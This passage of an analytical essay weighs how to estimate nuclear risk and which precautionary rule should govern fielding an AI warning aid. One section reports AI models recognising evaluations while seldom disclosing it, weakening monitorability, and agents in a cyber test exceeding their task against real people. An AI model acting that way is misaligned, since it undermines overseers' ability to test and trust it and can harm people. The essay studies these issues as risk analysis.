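One objection is that an unsound argument could also have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the calculated risk is one in many millions, almost any correction will raise it. Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, so nobody could establish that a risk is low. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two analyses each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. The second analysis would reduce the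 doubt much less if it used the same simulator and the same account of launch procedures as the first.

The formula shows that a single analysis cannot support a figure as low as 1 in 10,000,000. Higher estimates are much less affected, and Hellman's 1 per cent a year would hardly change. The formula does not provide a better estimate, because in these examples the answer comes almost entirely from guesses about how often analysts go wrong and how likely disaster is when they do.

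### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to a disaster but did not. Williams, Karger and colleagues compare six lists of nuclear near misses in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The longest, from the Future of Life Institute, has 24 between 1956 and 2016. The shortest, by the analyst Bruno Tertrais, has three between 1945 and 2017, because it includes only cases in which someone very seriously considered using nuclear weapons.

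The length of a list of near misses does not by itself change the upper limit on the risk, though a longer list sounds more alarming. With 24 near misses in 60 years and no launch, the limit on the chance that a near miss becomes a launch is 3/24, or 12.5 per cent. Multiplying this by 0.4 near misses a year gives a limit of 5 per cent a year. If a stricter analyst accepted only 12 of the cases, the limit for each near miss would double to 25 per cent, but the frequency would halve to 0.2 a year. The annual limit would still be 5 per cent, because the number of near misses cancels out, leaving 3 divided by the number of years.

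Analysts have to learn from the details of near misses, which people interpret differently. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to Scouras, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedure required three officers to consent, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface instead. The safeguard worked because one particular officer objected. To estimate a probability, analysts would need to know how often another officer in that position would have agreed, which they cannot learn from a single case.

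It is easier to count how many safeguards were left in a near miss. The National Academies committee recounts that a technical malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan in March 2022. All of India's safeguards against an accidental launch had failed, so peace depended on how Pakistan reacted. The launch is a more serious warning than a false alarm that an officer dismisses within a minute, even though neither led to war.

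Some incidents also expose a fault that could recur elsewhere. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee where the United States stores uranium for weapons. They hit the storage building with sledgehammers before a single guard stopped them. To save money, the site had combined a new alarm system with its old one, and the combination produced about ten times as many false alarms. The minister could create the same problem by adding the warning aid's alarms to those her officers already receive. She can check for it by counting alarms per shift, without knowing the probability of war.

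Near misses are frequent enough to support comparisons. During a shadow trial, engineers could record every false assessment, which check would have caught it and how many checks remained after that. A rise in cases that only the last check would have caught would be a warning well before a disaster. The record is useful only if people report honestly. If commanders punish officers for false alarms, they will report fewer of them and the system will look safer than it is.

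### Accidents in other complex systems

Nuclear command has so far avoided the kind of disaster that other industries have had. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites the catastrophes at the Chernobyl reactor, on two American space shuttles and on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which all occurred despite careful design, training and several back-ups. The report attributes such accidents to complexity, which hides how parts affect one another, and to tight coupling, which lets one part's failure spread before anyone can intervene. A warning system with only minutes to assess an attack is probably both complex and tightly coupled.

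The shuttle also shows that a short record without losses is weak evidence of safety. NASA flew 24 missions without losing a shuttle, then lost *Challenger* on the 25th. Those 24 flights had ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5 per cent. At that rate, 24 flights without a loss would happen about 70 per cent of the time.

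*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Some of them, including Roger Boisjoly, still warned against the launch because they knew how cold weather affected the seals in the booster rockets. Their knowledge of this mechanism was good enough evidence to act on without an agreed probability. An engineer who found that the warning aid misread satellite data whenever a radar went offline would be in a similar position.

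UNIDIR concludes that accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems. This does not establish how often they happen, because even a once-in-a-million-years failure is inevitable if the system runs for long enough. Studying famous disasters also leaves out the complex systems that never had one. An analyst can look for the causes of these disasters in her own system, but she has no good reason to apply the space shuttle's failure rate to nuclear warning systems.

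UNIDIR's caution about relying on human supervisors is more useful. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which greater machine autonomy sometimes increased operators' mental workload and made it harder for them to understand what the system was doing. Simulated shifts could show whether the warning aid has that effect on the minister's officers.

### What experts estimate

The National Academies committee concluded that information from experts is often all analysts have for some parts of nuclear risk. The table shows median answers from several surveys, most of them from the comparison by Williams and colleagues. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The yearly figures come from spreading each forecast evenly over its period.

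| Survey | Event | Group | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Same tournament | Same event | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.06% |
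| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| Same survey | Same event | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
| Same survey | Same event | 401 members of the public | 10% | 0.5% |

The surveys asked about different events, which explains part of the variation between their results. The disagreement within each group is more informative. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of the experts put the probability at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 18.5 per cent or more. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent.

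Superforecasters have proven records on questions that were settled fairly soon, but nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars. Waiting will hardly show whose forecasts were right. The median expert gave a peaceful world in 2045 a 95 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave it 99 per cent, so that outcome would barely favour one forecast over the other. The Lugar Survey put the chance of a nuclear attack in the following decade at 20 per cent. None occurred, but there was an 80 per cent chance of that even if the forecast was correct.

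Estimates for particular crises vary more. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, most likely through an accident or false alarm. In March 2022, eight successful forecasters estimated a person's chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. Their answers differed by a factor of several million, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

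Carnegie ran three workshops in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. The 36 participants included forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on each country. Every scenario began with 25 deaths in 2029. Participants estimated the chance of each further step, from 100 more deaths, to a nuclear alert, to regional nuclear use, to a nuclear attack on an American state.

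For one Chinese scenario, estimates of that final outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. One participant's answers implied that roughly one crisis in eleven would lead to such an attack, while another's implied roughly one in a billion trillion. Some of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1 per cent chance gets 1 in 10 billion.

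Carnegie argues that the spread reflects real disagreement about escalation and is not a product of the method. The argument is only partly convincing, because the organisers also report that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities. But participants did disagree about how a war would unfold. On average, they put the chance that an all-out war would follow the route they thought most likely at 70 to 75 per cent. Yet for every scenario the group picked between five and eight different routes as the most likely, so many of them must have been overconfident. Specialists' estimates of escalation did not differ systematically from those of forecasters.

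The workshops were more useful for finding places to intervene. The answers implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 further people would have died by the time an opponent put its nuclear forces on alert. Carnegie concludes that governments should pay more attention to preventing early alerts. The minister's warning aid could affect this step. Even if a false alarm did not lead to a launch, it might lead her government to raise its alert level, and the rival might do the same.

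Forecasters have also considered AI's risk indirectly. Williams and colleagues asked how much a policy of AI risk assessment would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert answered 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 7 per cent, and nobody thought the policy would increase the risk. If it worked only by preventing AI-related failures, these answers would imply that AI accounts for at least that share of the danger. But respondents may also have assumed that governments willing to adopt such a policy would be on better terms with each other. In the same survey, the median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, although many strategists would regard that as a serious threat to stability.

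The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Professional forecasters estimate how likely confidence-building measures are to succeed, with particular attention to AI in nuclear command.

Numbers are still better than vague words if they come with a range. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a 30 per cent chance of success and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as favourable. Scouras notes that people are poor at judging how wide a range should be, so asking experts for one does not fully solve the problem. The minister's analyst could therefore practise with questions whose answers can be checked, asking specialists each month how many false assessments the aid will make in its shadow trial and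 giving more weight to those who predict well. That would improve their estimates of the aid's errors, but it would not show which specialists understand the rival's leaders.

### Why military AI is harder to measure

Secrecy distorts nearly all of this evidence. The story of the Soviet submarine became public only in 2002, forty years later, and Scouras presumes that other close calls remain unknown. Governments also choose what to release, and an incident that ended with an officer's good judgement is easier to admit than one that ended by luck. A count of published near misses with AI may therefore reflect what governments disclose more than the actual danger.

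According to Duck of Minerva, an international-relations blog, campaigners against autonomous weapons have no casualty statistics or survivors' testimony of the kind that supported earlier disarmament campaigns. Opponents of a ban can use this lack of evidence to ask for more research before anyone acts. Critics of the warning aid could make a similar demand by insisting on a proof of safety that no test could provide.

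Engineers may replace a model before they have learned much about it. Suppose the contractor updates the aid every year. A year of service without a false assessment rules out only rates above three a year, and the illustrative rate in the event tree is two. If the count restarts with each update, the aid's time in service can never show that it meets even that modest rate. Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running each new version on recorded data. But developers who see the same recordings every year will tend to fix the errors that appear in them and may miss new ones.

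Another problem is that the 3/*n* rule assumes trials resemble the cases the system will meet, while an opponent can choose inputs that make the system fail. Suppose the aid misreads 1 input in 10,000. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random trials without a mistake. An opponent with a copy of the software could try 50,000 inputs, which would give it a 99 per cent chance of finding one that works, and then use that input whenever it wanted. The failure rate in an attack would be close to 100 per cent, even though the aid had passed its test. Testers can reduce this danger by searching for failures as an opponent would, but they cannot measure the risk from methods that nobody has invented yet.

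War also changes the conditions in which systems are used. Radars may be damaged, communications jammed and officers exhausted, all at once. Exercises can reproduce some of this, but officers usually know that an exercise is not real. If testers stage ten false alarms a year, an officer may assume the eleventh alarm is another test. She would then appear to show good judgement in the trial, but she might dismiss a real attack for the same reason.

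AI models can have a similar problem. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, tests by the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

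A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and recognises 800 of them. Applied to all 1,000, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its rate of bad behaviour. If recognising a test makes the model behave better, only the other 200 tests show how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper limit rises to 1.5 per cent. This matters little for a warning aid that only turns sensor data into a percentage, but a great deal for a language model that drafts responses for the head of government.

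Tests can also affect the outside world. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave AI agents internet access and some of them went beyond their task, taking sustained action against real people. Other organisations had similar incidents, and the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls. Realistic conditions make a test more informative but also make a failure during it more dangerous.

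A model that drafts military options might also treat a real crisis as an exercise, especially if its developers trained and tested it mainly on simulated ones. Nobody has shown this in a nuclear setting. The minister could test for this by giving the model the same crisis with different labels, such as "exercise" and "live", and comparing its advice. A large difference would be a reason not to rely on the exercise results, but a small one would offer only limited reassurance, because the model might recognise both versions as tests.

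Finally, a rival reacts to what it believes about the warning aid, whether or not the belief is true. That reaction could be dangerous even if the aid had never made a mistake, so counting the aid's errors would not reveal the danger. Specialists would have to estimate it almost entirely by judgement, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the rival's fears add nothing to the risk.

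## Choosing a precautionary rule

The minister has to decide whether to field the warning aid even though nobody can measure its risk well. The precautionary principle is meant for such decisions, but it has no agreed wording. Under one version she could field the aid with safeguards, and under another she would have to refuse it.

### The parts of a precautionary principle

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions of the precautionary principle combine a harm, some uncertainty about it, and an action to prevent it. Anyone applying the principle must decide which harm counts, how much evidence justifies acting, and what the action should be. Some versions also assign the burden of proof.

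A precautionary rule for the warning aid could name the harm as nuclear war, or only as a false alarm that reaches the head of government. The evidence the rule requires matters just as much as the harm it names. If the minister waited for a recorded case of an officer believing one of the aid's false alarms, the aid would pass today, because no officer has used it. No warning system would ever pass if any conceivable danger were enough to block it.

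The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under it, governments may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective precautions where damage might be serious or irreversible. Governments can still consider costs. If the contractor opposed a shadow trial because nobody had proved the aid dangerous, the minister could reject that argument under this principle, but she would still have to decide whether a trial was the right measure.

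The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, is much stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causal link is unproven, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The harm need not be serious or irreversible. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) traces the strong version to the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" if their possible harmful effects are not fully understood.

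Wingspread also requires an open, democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. This requirement is hard to meet for a nuclear warning system, because the minister cannot publish how the aid works and many of the people a mistaken launch would kill live in the rival state.

Reversing the burden of proof requires the contractor to show that the aid is safe to a chosen standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is a common misconception that the proponent must prove perfect safety. Too strict a standard would amount to a ban. For example, no test could demonstrate a rate of less than one accidental launch in ten million years. The burden also affects what people find out, because if the aid counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the contractor has a reason not to look for its faults.

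Some philosophers treat precaution as a rule about evidence. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid announcing an effect that does not exist. A regulator may prefer to risk that mistake, because wrongly approving a dangerous product can do more harm than wrongly rejecting a safe one. Toxicologists apply this idea when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100. Until she has better evidence, the minister could similarly assume that the aid's false-alarm rate in a crisis is ten times the rate in its trial. The factor of ten is illustrative, and would be a margin of safety rather than an estimate of the true rate.

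She should not apply the same thinking to the aid's settings, because a more sensitive aid also gives more false alarms. Caution about approving the aid and caution about missing an attack can have opposite effects on the risk of war.

### Gardiner's rule for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It builds on maximin, the worst-case rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

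The worst-case rule is far too cautious as a general policy. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Someone following the rule must choose the first option, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. They give up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the 15 is 99 per cent likely.

Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

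1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner gives insurance as an everyday example. A homeowner may not know how likely a fire is, but the premium is small, losing the house would be ruinous, and house fires are a realistic possibility.

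The warning aid clearly meets only some of these conditions. The minister has no reliable probability that it will fail in a crisis, and such a failure is realistic and could be unacceptable. But she cannot care little about the possible gain, because a reliable aid would make nuclear war less likely. On one reading of the second condition, some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This doesn't help her, because the present procedure could also cause a nuclear war. For the same reason, refusing the aid doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum.

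Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise a similar objection to using the rule in climate policy. The rule works when people can avoid a catastrophe with relatively little sacrifice. If the precaution carries grave risks of its own, they argue, people must weigh one risk against another. They also note that Rawls imagined one decision-maker with two well-defined options and no chance to revise the choice. The minister's situation is closer to this than that of a conference of governments would be, but she can revise her choice.

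*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. A captain in fog, for example, might slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn without calculating the worst case. This fairly describes how careful people behave, but a captain still needs some way to decide whether to leave port.

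### Precautions in attack

The law of war contains a separate duty with a confusingly similar name, "precautions in attack", which requires armed forces to protect civilians from particular strikes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

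These precautionary duties already constrain autonomous weapons. In the ICRC's view, a commander cannot excuse failing to take a precaution by saying that the weapon acted too fast for anyone to intervene. If another weapon would have let a person stop the strike and spare civilians, the commander may have had a duty to use it instead.

Unlike the rules on precautions in attack, the precautionary principle concerns whether to adopt a technology whose dangers are still uncertain. A strike can meet every requirement for precautions in attack and still damage strategic stability. Bombing an early-warning radar in an empty desert, for example, might harm no civilians but still cause inadvertent escalation. A minister would learn very little about that danger from a lawyer's approval of the strike.

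### How precaution entered weapons policy

Environmental lawyers developed most of the official versions of the precautionary principle, so anyone who wants to apply it to weapons needs a legal way to do so. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016) propose one in *Autonomy and uncertainty*. They find uncertainty in the debate about autonomous weapons over what autonomy means, when such weapons will arrive, and how they will behave in unstructured and fast-changing surroundings. They argue that international environmental law offers principles for dealing with these uncertainties, and that states could consider them when reviewing new weapons.

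Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review covers the law of war and any other applicable rule of international law, so it could include environmental principles.

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos also explain why such a review should start early. If lawyers define an autonomous weapon as one that can find and attack targets lawfully, the only conclusion they can reach is that it is legal if the engineers' claims are true. This skips the question of what standards should govern the weapon's design, testing and authorisation. A contractor would make the same mistake by describing the warning aid as "a system that reliably detects attacks", because the minister needs to find out whether it does.

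A state could challenge the argument in two ways. It could deny that the precautionary principle is a binding rule that applies to weapons. It could also argue that software which only informs officers falls outside the review, because the review covers weapons and methods of warfare.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) relies more on due diligence, a state's duty to take the reasonable preventive and precautionary measures expected of a well-run government. International tribunals have applied this duty to weapons. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the 1946 deaths of British sailors because it had not warned ships about a minefield in its waters. Saxon also cites the Iranian airliner shot down by the US warship *Vincennes*. The ship's display contributed to the shootdown because it did not show whether the aircraft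 was climbing or descending. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay nearly $132 million over the incident.

That case is relevant to the minister because her aid is also a display that officers will rely on. But Saxon is mainly concerned with who is responsible after harm occurs. After a nuclear war there might be no court to award damages and no government able to pay them, so the threat of liability is a poor substitute for making a good decision beforehand.

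#### Cluster munitions and the burden of proof

The campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, reversed the burden of proof in practice. In earlier talks, governments had generally treated these weapons as lawful unless someone showed otherwise. Commanders weighed military need against civilian harm case by case, and critics who wanted a general ban had to show that the harm would outweigh the benefit across many situations.

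A separate series of meetings, the Oslo Process, began in February 2007 from the opposite assumption. Its draft definition covered every munition that released explosive bomblets, and governments that wanted an exception had to argue for it. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a convention banning the weapons. According to the ICRC, the exceptions include munitions with fewer than ten bomblets, provided each bomblet can detect and attack a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself.

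The evidence on failure rates shows why the burden of proof mattered. Trials of one Israeli bomblet, the M85, had suggested that 1 per cent would fail to explode, leaving a danger to civilians. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian researchers put the rate at about 10 per cent. Governments that used cluster munitions had collected little data of their own on how often the weapons failed in combat, and they had little reason to collect more while the weapons were presumed acceptable.

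The precedent offers limited support. The negotiators did not explicitly invoke the precautionary principle, and they could cite decades of civilian casualties, whereas the warning aid has no record. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. The case shows that a group of governments can shift the burden of proof for a weapon, but not that nuclear powers would accept the same shift for their own warning systems.

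#### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC prefers two older precedents, in which states banned weapons before anyone used them widely. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed certain exploding bullets, and a protocol to a 1980 convention outlawed lasers designed to blind. Compliance was easier because no army had to give up a weapon it depended on. The ICRC contrasts these weapons with landmines and nuclear weapons, which military powers are reluctant to renounce before their rivals do.

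Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects that this would include many autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and to restrict all others by target, area, duration and scale of use.

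The ICRC bases its proposal on the law of war. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot limit the attack to military targets. But the proposal resembles a strong precautionary rule, because not knowing how a weapon will behave would be enough to prohibit it, without proof that it had harmed anyone.

The paper explicitly excludes software that supports human decisions, so its proposal would not cover the warning aid. The minister could still apply its test by asking whether her engineers can predict which kinds of input will make the aid report an attack. If they cannot, she has a good reason not to field it yet. A complete ban on unpredictable aids is harder to justify than a ban on unpredictable weapons because officers can check an aid's output and reject it, though this reason is weaker if they rarely do so.

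### A decision table for the warning aid

Numbers make the differences between these rules clearer. The table gives illustrative figures for the added yearly risk of nuclear war, in millionths, compared with not fielding the aid. A negative number means the risk falls.

| Option | Aid is unreliable | Aid is reliable | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 100 | −20 | 100 | 100 |
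| Trial | 5 | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Do not field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The trial changes the risk slightly even though officers never see the output, because engineers can compare the aid's record with the officers' reports. That comparison may reveal mistakes in the present procedure if the aid is reliable, but may mislead the engineers if it is not.

Under the worst-case rule, the minister would not field the aid, because refusing it adds nothing to the risk in either case. She would also give up a trial that could add at most 5 millionths to the risk.

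Under the least-regret rule, the best option is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the trial. Regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome available in the same case. If the aid is reliable, fielding it would have cut the risk by 20, so refusing it brings a regret of 20 and the trial a regret of 15. If it is unreliable, refusing it would have been best, and fielding it brings a regret of 100. The largest regret is therefore 15 for the trial, 20 for refusing and 100 for fielding. Unlike the worst-case rule, this method counts lost benefits, but it needs numerical estimates of the outcomes, not just a ranking.

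Neither rule uses probabilities. If the minister is willing to estimate the chance *u* that the aid is unreliable, she can compare expected values:

- field: 100*u* − 20(1 − *u*) = 120*u* − 20
- trial: 5*u* − 5(1 − *u*) = 10*u* − 5
- do not field: 0

Fielding has the lowest expected risk if *u* is below about 14 per cent. The trial is best from there to 50 per cent, and above that she should not field. She does not need a precise probability. If her advisers' estimates all fall between 20 and 40 per cent, the trial is the best choice whichever estimate is right.

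Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule between expected value and the worst case, which gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. If the aid has a 10 per cent chance of being unreliable, the better outcome gets a weight of 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the worse one gets 0.19. Fielding the aid would lower the expected risk by 8 millionths, but under these weights it counts as an increase of about 3 millionths, so the trial becomes the better choice. Applying the rule to the whole table, the minister would field the aid only if *u* were below about 7 per cent, and would refuse even a trial if *u* were above about 29 per cent.

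Reasonable people differ over how much extra weight to give bad outcomes, and squaring is only an example. But Buchak argues that someone choosing for others, without knowing their attitudes to risk, should give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. This rule fits the minister's position better than the worst-case rule. She is deciding for millions of people who have not agreed to the gamble, but they would also benefit from a safer warning system.

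### When refusing is also dangerous

Sunstein objects to the strong precautionary principle mainly because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new medicine protects people from its side effects but may let others die for lack of it. A ban on nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may increase the use of coal. In Sunstein's military example, the US Navy could protect whales and dolphins by suspending exercises at sea, but it would then be somewhat less ready for war.

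One precautionary rule in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy removes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. This rule would paralyze the minister by removing every option, since the present warning procedure could also lead to nuclear war.

Sunstein thinks the strong version appeals to people because they notice only some of the dangers. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they fear new risks more than familiar ones. An error by an AI program is easy to picture, while the yearly risk from ageing radars and tired officers attracts little attention. He does not object to the weak version, and he accepts that governments should take unlikely catastrophes seriously as long as they weigh the risks on every side.

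The American military has made a similar argument about speed. In a January 2026 memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Pete Hegseth called delay a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The public text does not estimate either risk, and it neither mentions nuclear warning nor makes an exception for it.

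The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to remove, sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and asks for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release. That schedule leaves no time for a year-long shadow trial of each new model. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology instead of by reliability. This is somewhat unfair, since the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", but a warning aid's impact could look excellent for years before its first serious false alarm.

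The decision table should still include the argument about speed. A rival might use AI to gain an advantage, for instance with decoys that confuse officers following the present procedure. The minister's government might then fear a disarming strike and become quicker to launch. The illustrative table adds this case. All risks are still in millionths and compared with refusing the aid when the rival has no advantage.

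| Option | Aid is unreliable | Aid is reliable | Rival gains an advantage | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 100 | −20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Trial | 5 | −5 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Do not field | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 140 |

Refusing the aid now has the worst possible outcome, so the worst-case rule leads to the trial. The least-regret rule also leads there. Sunstein's objection therefore holds for a precautionary rule that covers only the danger of acting. When the table also includes the danger of waiting, the worst-case rule still gives an answer, which is to run the trial rather than do nothing.

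However, this also shows how easily someone could manipulate the rule. If someone adds a fourth case, in which the rival mistakes the aid, or even its trial, for preparation to fight a nuclear war, the minister's choice can change. With illustrative risks of 250 for fielding, 200 for the trial and 0 for refusing, the worst outcomes become 250, 200 and 150, and the minister should again refuse, so whoever imagines the most frightening case decides the result. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic matters a great deal because people must then support a frightening case with evidence before adding it to the table.

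Weighting such cases by their probability limits their effect. Suppose there are three mutually exclusive cases: the aid is unreliable (30 per cent), the aid is reliable (65 per cent), or the rival gains an advantage (5 per cent). The expected added risk is then about 1 for running the trial, 7.5 for refusing the aid and 17.5 for fielding it at once. The danger of delay counts against refusing the aid, but it does little to justify skipping the trial. Even if the rival had a 50 per cent chance of gaining an advantage, fielding at once would be best only if the chance of unreliability were below about 30 per cent.

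Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, challenge the argument about speed more directly. They point out that American engineers developed modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race does not by itself require lower safety standards. They also argue that unreliable and insecure AI could weaken the country that adopts it first, because opponents would exploit the AI's faults. They want elected representatives and regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable, with technologists only estimating it.

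Their historical point is persuasive, though it doesn't rule out that a rival could gain from fielding AI sooner. They go too far for the minister's purposes when they reject human performance as a standard for military AI. They are right that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so matching the officers' average error rate would not make the aid safe. But she still has to compare the aid with the officers, because she will rely on them if she refuses it.

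### Reversibility, information and proportion

The minister can refuse the aid now and field it next year, but she cannot undo a war that it causes. Fielding the aid is also only partly reversible, since officers may lose skills and a rival may already have ordered new missiles in response. This favours waiting when the other considerations are closely balanced. It does not settle the matter, because a rival could gain an advantage that is permanent or that leads to a war before the minister reconsiders.

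Waiting is most valuable when the minister learns something from it. The decision table covers a single year, so it leaves out most of the value of a trial. Suppose the decision affects ten years, and a one-year trial would show for certain whether the aid is reliable. If the chance of unreliability is 10 per cent, fielding the aid at once would reduce the expected risk by 8 millionths a year, or 80 millionths over the decade. Running the trial first would reduce it by 4 millionths in the first year. The minister would then field the aid only if it proved reliable, so there is a 90 per cent chance of reducing the risk by 20 millionths a year for the other nine years, an average of 162 millionths. The total reduction is 166 millionths, about twice as much as from fielding at once.

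With these illustrative numbers and no rival advantage, immediate fielding is better only if the chance of unreliability is below about 1.5 per cent. The limit was 14 per cent in the one-year table. It is lower here because a year of delay does little harm compared with nine years of relying on a bad aid.

Real trials are less informative. Suppose a trial passes every reliable aid but also half of the unreliable ones, and the initial chance that an aid is unreliable is 30 per cent. An aid that passes still has an 18 per cent chance of being unreliable, and fielding it would slightly raise the expected risk. The minister would have waited a year and still have no good reason to field the aid. Before approving a trial, she should ask which results would change her mind. If none would, the trial would only delay the decision, and the Pentagon would be right to be impatient.

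Proportion limits how far precaution should go. In the philosopher Daniel Steel's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a precaution must not be one that the same rule would forbid, and the government should choose the least costly of the precautions that remain. Suppose the minister's rule is to avoid anything that might add more than 50 millionths to the yearly risk. If a bare possibility is enough evidence, the figures in the table with the rival's advantage mean that the rule forbids fielding at 100, the trial at 60 and refusal at 150, so it contradicts itself, as Sunstein would predict.

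Steel would demand stronger evidence until the rule no longer forbids everything. The minister might act only on dangers for which someone has demonstrated a mechanism. If engineers have found that the aid misreads satellite data when a radar goes offline, but the rival's advantage is still speculative, her rule forbids fielding the aid but allows the trial and refusal. If intelligence officers then find the rival testing decoys that defeat her radars, the evidence is strong on both sides. Steel's tests prevent a rule from contradicting itself, but she still has to compare the sizes of the risks.

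The economist Alan Randall adds that a good precaution should both protect people from the threat and produce evidence about it. He would accept weaker evidence of danger as grounds for such a precaution than for one that only protects. A shadow trial does both, because it keeps an untested percentage away from the officers while engineers learn how often it is wrong. Refusing the aid outright protects slightly better against its errors but produces no information about them.

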